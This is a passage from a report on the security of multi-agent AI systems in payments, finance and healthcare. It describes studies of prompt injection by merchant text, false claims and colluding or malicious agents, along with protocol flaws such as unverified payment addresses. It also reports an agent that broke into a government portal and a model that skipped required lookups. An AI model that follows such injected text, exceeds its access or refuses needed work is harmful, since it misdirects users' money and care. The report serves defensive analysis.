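| Does this payment belong to this purchase? | The Payment Mandate is tied to one checkout. |
| Did the user authorise the agent? | The verifier checks a signature from the user or an approved provider of agents. |
| Are the price and the payee acceptable? | The verifier checks them only if the mandate contains limits on them. |
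| Would the user have chosen this product with accurate information? | No check. |
| May one shopping agent pass its authority to another? | Outside the current specification. |

The last row matters most for groups of agents. AP2 could in principle support delegation between shopping agents, but the specification doesn't define how. A company that wants delegation therefore has to design its own rules for what the second agent may do.

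### A valid signature on the wrong purchase

In January, *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) tested prompt injection against AP2 in ten trials of a single shopping task. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), a much larger study in September, used Google's unmodified sample code with fictional users and payment methods. The users were honest, and the attacker was a merchant who could put misleading text in product listings.

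The merchant's text could interfere with the purchase at three points:

| What the text changed | Success rate | Evidence left behind |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looked up another user's payment method. | 90% of 50 trials | A request for the wrong account |
| The agent put the wrong items, price or payee in the cart. | 56% of 50 trials | A cart that differs from the listing |
| The agent chose a dearer product because of a false claim about stock or product lines. | 73.3% of 90 trials | None |

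The first two rates are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample code's default model, and the third is for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The researchers reworded the first two attacks over three rounds. In the first round, these attacks succeeded only 32% and 14% of the time. The published rates therefore apply to a persistent attacker who can practise on the same model.

The third attack is the hardest to stop because the text gives the agent a false fact rather than an instruction, much like the letter in the supplier example that falsely reported a staff member's confirmation. The agent reasons correctly from that fact and chooses the wrong product. The signed cart accurately names a product that the merchant offered, at the advertised price.

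The 17 Google models in the study accepted such claims in 23.3% to 73.3% of trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted them in 41.1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 accepted them in only 1.2%, and tended to check availability with the merchant or decline to recommend the unfamiliar brand. A model can therefore learn to treat a seller's claim as unverified, but a merchant or payment company can't choose which model the customer's agent uses.

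Two other systems had the same weakness as AP2. On uAgents, a toolkit from Fetch.ai, the false claim changed the agent's choice in 30 of 30 trials. On CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents and their payments, it did so in 29 of 30. Without the claim, neither system chose the more expensive product in any of 30 trials.

Louck and colleagues also tested Google's consumer assistant. When a user pasted the false claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched a web page containing a claim of this kind, it recommended the more expensive product in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the wording. Its protection evidently worked on the user's messages but not on retrieved pages, where it would normally encounter a merchant's text.

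AP2's limits worked well when they were set. One of Google's two sample shopping agents leaves them empty, and the other sets a list of approved payees and a price range. The researchers applied the second agent's limits to manipulated purchases from 27 models. The payee list rejected all 634 redirected payments, and a ceiling at the requested price rejected all 534 inflated prices. But 597 carts with an unrequested extra item passed because the total had not changed.

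Louck and colleagues propose comparing the signed cart with the listing that the agent saw. In their tests, this blocked altered carts but accepted all 68 carts that resulted from false claims, since those carts matched the listing. They therefore added a rule requiring the user to confirm when a cheaper product would also have met the request. The rule flagged all 68 carts, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product with no stated budget. It interrupted none of the eight with a stated budget. Stating a budget avoids these interruptions, but it may also let a merchant promote a more expensive product that still fits the budget.

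Google accepted the report about payment methods as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer to it. Google was still reviewing the findings about false claims when the paper appeared.

### Payment addresses that nobody verified

Even a model that never believed a false claim would depend on the software that carries out the payment. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) examines that software in CoralOS, uAgents and AP2, and lists 33 flaws. It calls a flaw "structural" if an attack on it can succeed no matter which model the agent uses.

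The clearest case is in CoralOS. When it hires an agent from another server, it requests a payment address from that server. CoralOS accepted whatever address came back, without tying it to a verified identity, and named it as the recipient of an escrow, which holds the money until the work is done. An attacker who ran the other server could therefore collect the payment, and using a better model would not prevent this.

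In the test, CoralOS's real code accepted an attacker's address from a server that Louck had set up, then prepared a payment to the wrong recipient. This is strong evidence that the check is missing. No money moved, though the paper's term "payment hijack" suggests a finished theft. Louck had planned a transfer on a test network but could not get enough free test currency to complete it.

In a 2025 comparison, Louck, Dvir and Stulman had praised the CORAL protocol, which CoralOS implements, as the only one they studied with a secure payment design built in. Both findings can be true, because an escrow can work as designed, with sound cryptography, and still pay the wrong person if someone gives it the wrong address.

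In uAgents, agents look up one another's network addresses in a central directory, and the software did not check whether the directory's answer was signed. When Louck pointed the software at a false directory, it sent a message containing a mock payment credential to the attacker. A real attacker would first have to take control of the connection to the genuine directory, which the test did not attempt. Another uAgents flaw could lose money without an attacker. The software saved a different key from the one it had used to create a wallet, so after a restart the owner could no longer reach any funds in that wallet.

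AP2's sample code had 14 of the flaws. Some of the merchant's tools accepted requests from any program that could reach them over the network. Another flaw allowed a payment token to be spent twice, because the code marked it as used only after the payment. When the researcher reproduced this flaw, double spending never happened with a single process handling the payments. With two processes it happened in 30% to 57% of trials, and in every trial when the two processes were synchronised.

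The evidence is uneven across the three platforms. Louck demonstrated most of the CoralOS flaws on a running system, but only one of the 14 in AP2, and found the rest by reading the code. The AP2 code is a sample for developers, though the paper describes all three platforms as production systems. Three of the AP2 flaws exist only in the Python version of the sample, eight are in both the Python and Go versions, and three come from gaps in the protocol's design. Google's reward programme declined the AP2 reports. CoralOS and Fetch.ai had not responded substantively when the paper appeared in July.

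Louck also tested how often models follow a hostile payment instruction hidden in another agent's marketplace description. CoralOS always accepted the description without verifying it. In 180 trials per model, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash redirected the payment every time, Mistral Large did so 99% of the time, GPT-4o 68% and Llama 3.3 10%. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Claude 3 Haiku is a small, old model, so a firm can't infer resistance from a model's size or price.

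### The financial industry's own list of failures

FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, publishes a framework of AI risks for financial firms. Risk 28, FINOS's *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations*, covers harm that spreads from one agent to others. It names five ways this can happen, most of which resemble a case that researchers have already demonstrated or found in code:

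| FINOS failure type | What happens | A similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-to-agent communication compromise | Messages bring harmful data or instructions to another agent. | The research assistant got the financial assistant to buy shares. |
| Shared resource contamination | An agent corrupts a database or other store that several agents use. | An agent in *Agents of Chaos* shared a link to rules that an outsider could edit. |
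| Agent authority impersonation | An agent poses as a more privileged one or uses its credentials. | AP2's Python sample issued payment credentials without checking who was asking. |
| Cross-agent privilege inheritance | An agent gains access from another agent it works with. | A ServiceNow agent copied a restricted ticket using an administrator's rights. |
| Cascade failure propagation | A failure in one agent disrupts the agents that depend on it. | Neither Palo Alto Networks nor Louck tested this. |

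FINOS also gives financial examples. A customer service agent could pass manipulated information to an agent that assesses credit, or a fraud detection agent could wrongly clear a payment. A trading agent could also give false market data to a compliance agent, which then approves a trade that breaks the firm's risk limits.

Firms separate the person who makes a trade from the person who approves it, so that one dishonest or careless employee can't do both. In the trading example, two agents with separate names, credentials and instructions can still fail to provide this protection if the second relies on figures from the first. To provide it, the compliance agent would have to get its prices and positions from a source that the trading agent can't change.

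FINOS attributes most of these failures to a compromised agent, such as the malicious research assistant. This could lead a firm to overlook an agent that works normally but repeats a false statement from a loan application. The risk entry lists scenarios without incident counts or test results, so it helps a firm decide what to examine but not estimate how likely each failure is.

### Rules for suppliers, incidents and records

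*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) reports that bank regulators are increasing their scrutiny of AI, partly out of concern for financial stability. But most of the binding duties that affect agents are older and more general, and applying them to agents often involves some inference.

In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, investment firms, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. Under Article 28, a firm that uses an outside technology supplier remains fully responsible for its legal obligations. It must assess the supplier before signing a contract and keep a register of these contracts. Article 30 lists what the contracts must contain, including terms on data protection and help during an incident.

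These rules would probably cover an outside research agent that a bank uses under a continuing contract. It is less clear whether they cover an agent that the bank's software finds through an agent card and uses once, because DORA defines technology services as those provided "on an ongoing basis". Even so, a firm that lets its agents choose suppliers automatically would struggle to show that it had assessed each one in advance.

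DORA also requires firms to report major technology incidents. The first notice is due within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of it. An unwanted purchase of 10 shares is unlikely to count as major on its own, but a leak of many clients' conversations might. After such a leak, the firm would have to quickly find out which agents had received the data.

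Pape (2026) reports in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* that US banks must tell their regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours. For suppliers, the main text is June 2023 guidance from the three federal banking agencies, which says that using a third party does not reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and follow the law. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), from four trade groups, recommends changes to how banks and regulators handle third-party risk, so their approach may change.

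US guidance on models leaves a more obvious gap. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the other two agencies in April, replaced 2011 guidance. It covers testing, monitoring and models bought from suppliers but excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so banks must rely on their general risk management to choose controls for those systems. The guidance is not enforceable, although regulators can act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The accompanying notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced plans to ask for public comment on generative and agentic AI.

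In November, the OCC published a framework for its bank examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the US government's current term for AI. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure increase. It notes that a simple agent with permission to start transactions could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This fits the evidence from the share purchase, where access to a buying tool allowed a misleading conversation to lead to a trade.

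However, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework is advice to examiners and creates no new duties for banks. An examiner could therefore ask a bank how it limits its agents even if no specific rule sets those limits.

Firmer rules apply to trade records. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-3 requires brokers to record the terms and time of each customer order and who entered or accepted it. The record must also note if the customer entered the order electronically. In the EU, Article 26 of the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation requires investment firms to report their trades to regulators and identify the people and computer algorithms responsible for each investment decision.

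A firm could satisfy both rules after the 10-share purchase and still not know why it happened. The order record would show a purchase for the user's account, and an EU report would list the financial assistant as the algorithm, but neither would have to include the research assistant that prompted the purchase. Firms must also keep many of their business communications. A cautious firm would include messages between agents, but this is an interpretation, because regulators wrote the rules with people in mind.

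### Who bears the loss

Existing law determines who bears many of the losses from unauthorised payments and trades. But it is hard to decide whether a payment was unauthorised when the customer's own agent made it with valid credentials.

| Transaction | Settled rule | Unsettled for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer payment in the EU | The payment provider must refund an unauthorised payment promptly. The customer may bear up to €50 after a theft or loss, or everything after fraud or gross negligence. | Whether a customer has consented to a payment that a misled agent made |
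| Consumer bank transfer in the US | After losing a card or access code, a customer who reports it within two business days of finding out bears at most $50. Late reporting can cost more. | Whether giving an agent access counts as giving it to another person |
| Business transfer in the US | The business usually bears the loss if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure. | Whether a procedure that can't detect a misled agent is reasonable |
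| Share trade | A broker that trades without a client's authority generally has to compensate the client. | Whether an order from the client's own assistant has that authority |

Under the second Payment Services Directive, the source of the EU payment rules, a provider's record that someone used a payment method doesn't necessarily show that the customer authorised the payment. The American consumer rule, Regulation E, is less favourable to customers who give another person a card or code. If that person misuses it, the transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. A bank might argue that this covers an AI agent, but the regulation refers to people and organisations, and a customer could reply that software is neither.

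Liability for the 10 shares would depend largely on who provided the assistant that placed the order. If the broker supplied it, the client would have a strong claim that the broker's own system placed an order nobody had requested. If the client had installed it and given it a password, the broker would have received an apparently valid order from the client. The client might then have to pursue whoever ran the research assistant, which could be a company that is in another country or no longer exists.

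AP2's signatures would help establish the facts in a dispute because they can show what the user approved and what the merchant offered. However, the specification leaves dispute handling to others, and the same evidence could count against a customer who was misled. If the customer's agent bought a product because of a false claim about stock, every signature would still be valid, and the merchant could show that the agent had knowingly chosen the more expensive product. To dispute the payment, the customer would need a copy of the product description as the agent read it, which the signed cart may not contain.

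## Healthcare: patient records and clinical decisions

A hospital can't undo a misled agent's error once a patient has swallowed a drug they are allergic to, whereas a bank can often refund a mistaken payment. Hospitals also hold far more information about each patient than any single task needs, and much of it comes from outside, in referral letters, test reports and forms that patients fill in.

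Two harms matter most when agents handle patient information. A records agent may give another agent more of a patient's record than the task needs, which violates the patient's privacy even if the treatment is correct. An agent may also pass on a false finding, such as an invented test result, which the next agent treats as fact and uses in a clinical decision.

### An uploaded letter and a prescription

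In a hypothetical case, a hospital has an intake agent that summarises outside documents, a records agent that retrieves patient data, and an ordering agent that drafts prescriptions for a doctor to sign. A patient with a chest infection has a penicillin allergy on file. Someone uploads a letter, apparently from another clinic, stating that tests have ruled the allergy out. The letter might be forged or be about a different patient.

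The intake agent asks the records agent for background. The records agent sends the whole record, including notes on psychiatric treatment from years earlier. The intake agent then writes in a shared case file that, according to an uploaded letter, tests have ruled out the allergy. Another program tidies the file and shortens this to "penicillin allergy ruled out". The ordering agent reads the short version and drafts a prescription for amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

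| Handover | Missing check | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to intake agent | Source: nobody establishes that the clinic wrote the letter or that it concerns this patient. | A summary, with the letter a few clicks away |
| Intake agent to records agent | Authority: no rule limits how much of the record an agent may have for summarising a letter. | Nothing |
| Case file to ordering agent | Integrity: no software compares the shortened sentence with the one the intake agent wrote. | "Penicillin allergy ruled out", with no mention of a letter |
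| Ordering agent to doctor | Authority: no software confirms that a person entitled to remove an allergy has done so. | A finished prescription awaiting a signature |

The hospital's prescribing software may catch the error. It compares each order with the patient's allergy list, which still includes penicillin, and displays a warning. This check is valuable because it doesn't depend on anything the agents wrote. But doctors see many such warnings and dismiss a large share of them, and here the case file gives the doctor a plausible reason to do so. If one of the agents can edit the allergy list, the warning might never appear.

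Both weak points in the example are common, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026). The software that connects agents to health records typically grants broad access, and hostile text can arrive in intake forms, messages and uploaded documents.

### MedSentry's four arrangements

Designers often give a case to several agents in the hope that one will catch another's mistake. *MedSentry* (Chen, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different arrangements of agents withstand a malicious member. Its benchmark contains 5,000 harmful requests in areas such as medication misuse and medical fraud. Each team had five agents built on GPT-4o. The attack replaced one with an agent instructed to invent citations, fabricate evidence and pretend that other professionals agreed. Another model scored the team's answers from 0 to 90 against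 the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

The scores below average two measures, one for the full answer and one for its first 100 tokens. Higher is safer.

| Arrangement | How the agents work together | Normal score | With a malicious agent | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | They exchange messages with no leader. | 82.3 | 80.2 | 81.6 |
| Layers | Each layer passes its work to the next, and the last one summarises. | 78.1 | 75.0 | 76.1 |
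| Centralised | A leader hears the others and decides. | 75.9 | 72.2 | 74.8 |
| Shared pool | All of them read and write in one common store. | 76.0 | 69.1 | about 74.2 |

The shared pool lost the most, 8.7% on the first 100 tokens and 9.6% on the full answer, compared with less than 3% for the decentralised team. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the pool's open sharing, which lets one agent's false entry reach every other agent directly. The case file in the allergy example works the same way.

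The ranking holds for a single round of discussion. After three rounds, the centralised team's loss on the first 100 tokens had grown from 6% to 17.2%, while the shared pool's peaked at 13.8% in the second round. A hospital choosing an arrangement would therefore need to know how many rounds of discussion its agents will have.

For the defence, an enforcement agent gives each member a ten-item personality test adapted from psychological scales for traits such as manipulativeness. It watches members with high scores, cuts off any that then behave dangerously, and deletes what they wrote in the shared pool. This brought all four teams to within 3% of their normal scores. (The paper prints 76.0 for the defended shared pool, but that is its normal score, and the percentages given beside it imply about 74.2.)

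A personality test suits attacks that give an agent a malicious personality. The intake agent in the allergy example would pass it because the agent is honest and merely repeats a false letter. The requests in *MedSentry* were also harmful from the start, so the scores reflect how ethically a team responds to them. The scores don't measure how often a patient with an ordinary complaint would get the wrong treatment.

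### When every agent reads the same false note

Injected text can easily change a single model's advice. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, injections succeeded in 102 of 108 simulated conversations with commercial models, including some where the resulting advice would be dangerous in pregnancy.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested whether a team of agents does better. They added a misleading passage to the record in 591 exam-style clinical questions and counted how often a correct answer changed to the wrong one the attacker had chosen. They used two published designs, MDAgents and MedAgents. MDAgents assigns each case to one agent or a team, depending on its complexity, while MedAgents has specialist agents discuss a case until they agree.

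With Qwen3.8-27B, the attack succeeded 28.7% of the time against a single model, and 26.8% and 21.7% against the multi-agent systems MDAgents and MedAgents, respectively. With Llama-3.3-70B, using MDAgents instead of a single model raised the rate from 52.2% to 60.9%.

Voting among agents can correct a mistake only if some of them don't make it, and here they all read the same altered record. When MDAgents ran on Llama, most of the team agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five cases without an attack and in almost two thirds of cases with one. A doctor who saw five agents agree might reasonably take this as five independent opinions, although all five were based on the same sentence in the record.

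The attack that was hardest to stop was a note attributing the wrong answer to a consensus of experts. It contained no instruction and read like something a clinician might write. Even with the best existing defence against it, the note succeeded against MDAgents in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama.

When Sakib and colleagues had a model separately judge the injected passage against the patient's symptoms and test results, the model rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of the cases where it had just followed it. They used this result to build a defence that separates findings, such as a temperature or a blood count, from judgments, such as a diagnosis or recommendation, and removes any judgment that the findings don't support. The agents then decide again. This reduced the attack's success against MDAgents to 3.7% with Qwen and 7.4% with Llama, and barely affected accuracy on untouched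 records.

The method worked less well when the systems wrote recommendations in their own words. Harmful answers from MDAgents fell from 26.5% to 14.1% with Qwen and from 33.3% to 19.9% with Llama. The method also relies on the findings being genuine. It can detect when an expert's opinion conflicts with a blood test, but has much less evidence to check the opinion against if the blood test is false.

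### A colleague's wrong answer

In other studies, the false statement comes from another agent. In *Agents Catching Agents*, Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026) gave clinical questions to agents built on two Gemini 2.5 models, with and without scripted answers from other agents. When one other agent gave an arbitrary wrong answer, the tested agent adopted it in none of 20 cases. When two gave the same wrong answer, the tested agent adopted it in 15 of 40 cases, including 12 in which it had answered correctly on its own.

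The colleagues in that test gave only an answer, without an argument. In a separate set of 100 cases, the agent adopted a wrong answer 42% of the time when it was stated confidently and 14% of the time when it was hedged. This is worrying for a chain of agents, since summaries tend to drop hedges. A false result labelled as coming from an automated pre-screening system also raised the adoption of wrong answers by 22 to 53 percentage points in the text tests.

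On a set of hard questions, the agent adopted the other agents' wrong answer 64% of the time when it had no guidance on how to treat them, and 12% of the time when told to review them critically. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues also tested a referee that privately asks the agent the same question again without showing it the discussion. If the new answer is different, the discussion probably changed the agent's original answer. Among cases where the discussion had not changed the answer, the referee wrongly flagged 11% on one set of text questions and up to 22% elsewhere. A hospital could use the referee to select cases for closer review by a doctor, but the comparison doesn't show which of the two answers is right.

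Timing seems to matter too. In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) simulated a doctor agent that talks to a patient agent and then to a specialist agent, all running on GPT-4.1. They inserted wrong suggestions when the doctor's diagnosis was shifting most. Across 50 cases, accuracy fell from 50% to 48%, a difference of one case. But in 25 cases where the diagnosis shifted in both conversations, a wrong suggestion during the patient conversation cut accuracy from 60% to 32%. The samples are small, and the suggestions simulated advice from a human rather than from another agent.

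*Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (Bashir, Han and Shamszaman, 2025) reports the highest attack success rates. Four assistant agents all recommended the same wrong drug to an AI doctor, which then gave a wrong prescription for 98% to 100% of 50 questions. These figures overstate the effect of collusion because any departure from the guideline counted as a successful attack, even if the AI doctor resisted the assistants and named the right drug at a slightly different dose. A verifier agent that checked each prescription stopped every attack, but it had the guideline answer to each question, which is rarely available in real cases.

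*Beyond Single Systems*, an article on radiology, calculates how errors build up across a chain of agents. If five agents work in sequence and each is 95% accurate, the whole chain is right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). This assumes that the agents err independently and that none corrects an earlier mistake. The experiments above give reason to doubt that the errors are independent, since an agent that reads a wrong answer becomes more likely to give it.

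### How much of the record changes hands

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent that needed to verify something. Anyone who checked only the appointment confirmation that the scheduling agent returned would have found nothing wrong.

The study used 1,000 scenarios, a quarter of them in healthcare, in which a typical task needed 3 out of 29 sensitive fields. Across all sectors, data the task didn't need appeared in messages between agents in 68.8% of runs, in shared memory in 46.7%, and in final answers in 27.2%. A run counted if it exposed even one unneeded field, as in the over-exposure rate that Xu and colleagues used. Single agents leaked in 43.2% of their final answers, so dividing the work reduced leaks in final answers but moved more data internally. The models were GPT-4o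 and others of its generation.

Newer models differ widely in how often they fetch patient identities they don't need. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) gave single agents clinical tasks that didn't require a patient's identity, along with a tool that would reveal it. Claude Opus 4.8 never used the tool for these tasks. GPT-5.5 used it in 20.9% of trials without privacy instructions and almost never with them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus used it in 11% to 38% of trials overall.

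Those three models were especially easy to persuade with a claim of approval. With some privacy instructions in place, they looked up identities in about 1% of trials after a plain request, but in 43% to 76% when the request claimed, without evidence, that someone had approved the workflow. The reviewer in the supplier example made the same mistake. The claim came from a person in these tests, so the results don't show whether it would be as persuasive coming from an agent.

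Even under the strictest instructions, 48% to 93% of the three models' lookups left no identifier in the final answer, so a hospital would have to read the access log to find those lookups. Restraint can also interfere with necessary work. At one level of instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the lookups that other tasks did require.

### Minimum necessary and its exception for treatment

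In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs health data held by most providers and insurers and by companies that work for them. Its minimum necessary standard, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, requires them to make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request only the data they need for the purpose.

The standard does not apply when a healthcare provider requests or receives data for treatment. HHS, the US health department, confirms that one provider may send another a complete medical record for that purpose. So a transfer that *AgentLeak* would count as a leak can be lawful.

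The result for agents depends on who is asking and why:

- If another hospital's agent requests the patient's full record in order to treat the patient, the exception probably applies.
- If a billing agent requests the same record, the standard applies, and the psychiatric notes should normally stay out.
- If an agent reads records inside one hospital, the exception's wording doesn't clearly cover it, because it refers to disclosures and requests. For internal use, the hospital must limit access according to each worker's role. It would be sensible to give an agent a role in the same way, though the rule refers to a workforce of people.

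The rule also lets an organisation trust some requests for data from others covered by HIPAA. According to HHS, the discloser may treat such a request as the minimum necessary if that is reasonable under the circumstances. Regulators wrote this with hospitals and insurers in mind, and it is unclear whether such trust is reasonable when a model wrote the request just after reading a stranger's letter. Organisations may handle routine requests with a standard protocol, but they need criteria for reviewing unusual ones individually. An agent that words each request afresh could make the two kinds harder to tell apart.

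HIPAA's Security Rule applies to electronic records even during treatment. It requires organisations to use technical controls to limit access to authorised people and programs, protect records from improper changes, and verify the identity of whoever seeks access. These duties roughly match the checks of authority, integrity and source. The rule also requires organisations to record system activity for later examination, and Lee and colleagues recommend that each log entry also state the agent's task and purpose. Organisations must notify affected patients of most breaches within 60 days of discovery.

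The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter on this point. Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, and one exception covers care by professionals bound by secrecy. Even under that exception, Article 5 requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary, and Article 25 requires them to build this limit into their systems by default. If a European hospital's records agent sent a patient's whole record to an intake agent, the hospital would have to explain why the task needed it, even though the purpose was treatment.

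Under Article 33, the hospital generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator after becoming aware of a breach. The European Health Data Space Regulation, in force since 2025, will give patients a right to learn who has accessed their electronic records, but its main provisions on patient access don't apply until 2029.

### Little evidence from working hospitals

Hospitals have begun to connect agents to patient data. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* mentions pilots of products from OpenAI and Anthropic at multiple medical centres. But the experiments described here used exam questions, invented patients or archived data, and none followed a group of agents through the care of real patients. The wider literature is small too. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, a review of work from 2022 to 2025, included only 21 publications.

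*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) comes closest to field evidence, though the agents it covers don't treat patients. Nine agents ran for 90 days at a health technology company, on jobs such as development and operations. One agent's settings file contained 12 access keys for other services, and every program on another agent's machine could read all of that agent's credentials. Maiti works in the industry and designed the fix, but has little reason to exaggerate the company's mistakes. The findings show that a healthcare company can leave credentials exposed, but they don't show how clinical agents behave toward one another.

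No publicly known healthcare incident appears to have depended on trust between agents. In the best-known case of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal in June and reached non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Reports describe one agent getting past a website's controls, not one agent misleading another. Australia's prime minister said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). In another case, someone at Loma Linda University Health in California accidentally uploaded a file of patient information to an outside AI platform during a research study (Healthcare Facilities Today, *Loma Linda University Health Experiences Data Breach via AI Tool*).

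A case like the allergy letter might never appear in such reports, because an investigator would probably class it as a prescribing error by the doctor who signed.

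## Checks that do not depend on the model's judgment

In one step, the ordering agent in the allergy example concluded from the case file that the patient could take penicillin and drafted a prescription on that basis. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK*, a review of research on agent security, that a system should make these two decisions in different places. They divide an agent's work into belief (what it takes to be true), intention (what it plans to do) and permission (what the surrounding system lets it do). A stranger's text can change a model's beliefs and plans, but it can't change the permission if the software that grants permission never reads the text.

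Most systems grant an agent permission once, when it logs in, and leave it unchanged while the agent reads one document after another. The review calls this a "trust-authorization mismatch". For example, the same permission to read email lets an agent summarise meeting notes or collect password reset links.

Shi and colleagues propose comparing trust with risk before each action:

T(B, I) / R(P) ≥ θ

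T(B, I) is the trust in the agent's beliefs and intentions, calculated as the product of scores from 0 to 1 for factors such as the source of the information and the reliability of a tool. R(P) is the risk of the action. It equals the highest of three scores, which rate the sensitivity of the data, the difficulty of undoing the action, and how much else the action could affect. θ (theta) is a safety margin. A person decides if the ratio falls a little short of the margin, and the system refuses if it falls far short.

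In one of the review's examples, a web advertisement contains hidden instructions for an agent to transfer money. Trust is 0.027 and risk is 1, so the ratio of trust to risk is far below the required 1.5. But trust cannot exceed 1, so a transfer the user ordered would also fail. The review's other example has the same problem, with a risk of 0.9 and a required ratio of 1.2. Shi and colleagues assigned these scores by hand, and the formula is more useful as a list of things to weigh than as a working rule.

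They also prove that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. They use this to argue against fixed permissions, but it is a better argument against certifying agents before use. Software can enforce fixed permissions by blocking a forbidden action when an agent attempts it, without predicting anything.

The review finds that researchers have concentrated on filtering hostile text and detecting odd behaviour, and have neglected limits on what agents are permitted to do. Organisations can set such limits outside the model in several ways, each of which stops some attacks and misses others.

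### Proving who sent a message

OWASP (2025), a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, includes spoofed messages between agents among its ten risks for agentic applications. The usual remedy is to give each agent its own secret key. The agent's software signs each message with the key, and the receiver's software verifies the signature before the model reads the text. An impostor can't produce the signature, and any change to the text invalidates it. Including a single-use number in each message prevents an attacker from resending an old approval. PointGuard AI sells such controls, and its page *OWASP ASI07* recommends these measures along with directories of agents with signed cards.

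In the supplier example, signatures would stop another program from posting an approval in the reviewer's name. They would not stop the false confirmation in the letter, because the reader did send that report. A publisher can also sign a false agent card, and a thief can sign with a copied key.

### Access that shrinks at each handover

Narrowing a genuine agent's access limits what it can do if it is misled. For example, an orchestrator that can read and change every supplier record may need another agent to look up one supplier's telephone number. It can give that agent a token that only allows reading that supplier's record for ten minutes. Some token formats let any holder add restrictions but not remove them.

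The issuer can also tie a token to its holder, which must then prove with each request that it has a private key. Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard that combines these features for handovers between agents, but their broker does.

Narrower tokens also help when nobody is attacking. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary delegation, describes how agents can keep a user's goal through every handover while weakening, then dropping and finally breaking the limit the user set. For example, an orchestrator could summarize "prepare the refund, but ask me before sending it" as "handle the refund". If the refund agent's token doesn't allow it to send money, it can't send the refund, even though the summary left out the user's condition.

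The token should also reflect who asked for the work. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) hold that every delegation must preserve the requester's identity and permissions. In one simulated workflow from *EAIR*, their toolkit for testing groups of agents in companies, they check whether a more privileged agent disclosed anything outside a list of data fields the requester may receive.

However, an instruction can come from someone other than the requester. In the ServiceNow test, the request came from an administrator who was allowed to see everything that leaked. To prevent the leak, as soon as one agent read the ticket, the software would have had to limit all the agents' access to what the ticket's author could see. That rule is strict because an agent handling a customer's complaint often needs records the customer can't see.

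### A policy check before every action

A policy check is a program that runs between agents and their tools and compares each proposed action with written rules. It receives the action, its target and the identity behind it, but not the conversation. It can therefore stop a ticket-reading agent from making someone an administrator, even if the agent's model judges the change legitimate.

Entering a supplier's address is a permitted action, so the program would still let an agent enter a thief's address instead, unless the program could check the address against a record that the agents can't write to.

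A program that checks each action separately can also miss limits that apply to several actions together. Ma and colleagues describe service agents that each give a customer credit within their own approval limit. If the company caps compensation at $200 and three agents each give $80, every payment passes but the total is $240. To catch this, the program would have to check a running total, such as the payment ledger in the paper's simulated workflow.

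Someone also has to write the rules and revise them as the work changes. Rules that are too strict block legitimate tasks, which gives staff a reason to loosen them for every agent at once.

### Separate teams and a person's approval

AppOmni advised ServiceNow's customers to divide their agents into teams. This keeps agents that read text from strangers away from agents that can change records.

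The separation fails if two teams share a place where one writes and the other reads. In Google's repository, the triage agent was not in a team with the agents that could run commands, but a comment from one agent could still start another. An organisation has to look for shared storage, comments and message queues as well as direct calls. Some jobs also need agents from both teams, and each exception reopens a path between them.

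For these exceptions, the organisation can require a person's approval. The approval screen should show the recipient, amount or record taken directly from the proposed action, because an agent's summary may repeat the attacker's false claims. Ordinary software should control the screen and store the person's decision where no agent can write. Otherwise, an agent could invent the approval, as in Lisichkin's scenario of a falsified discussion.

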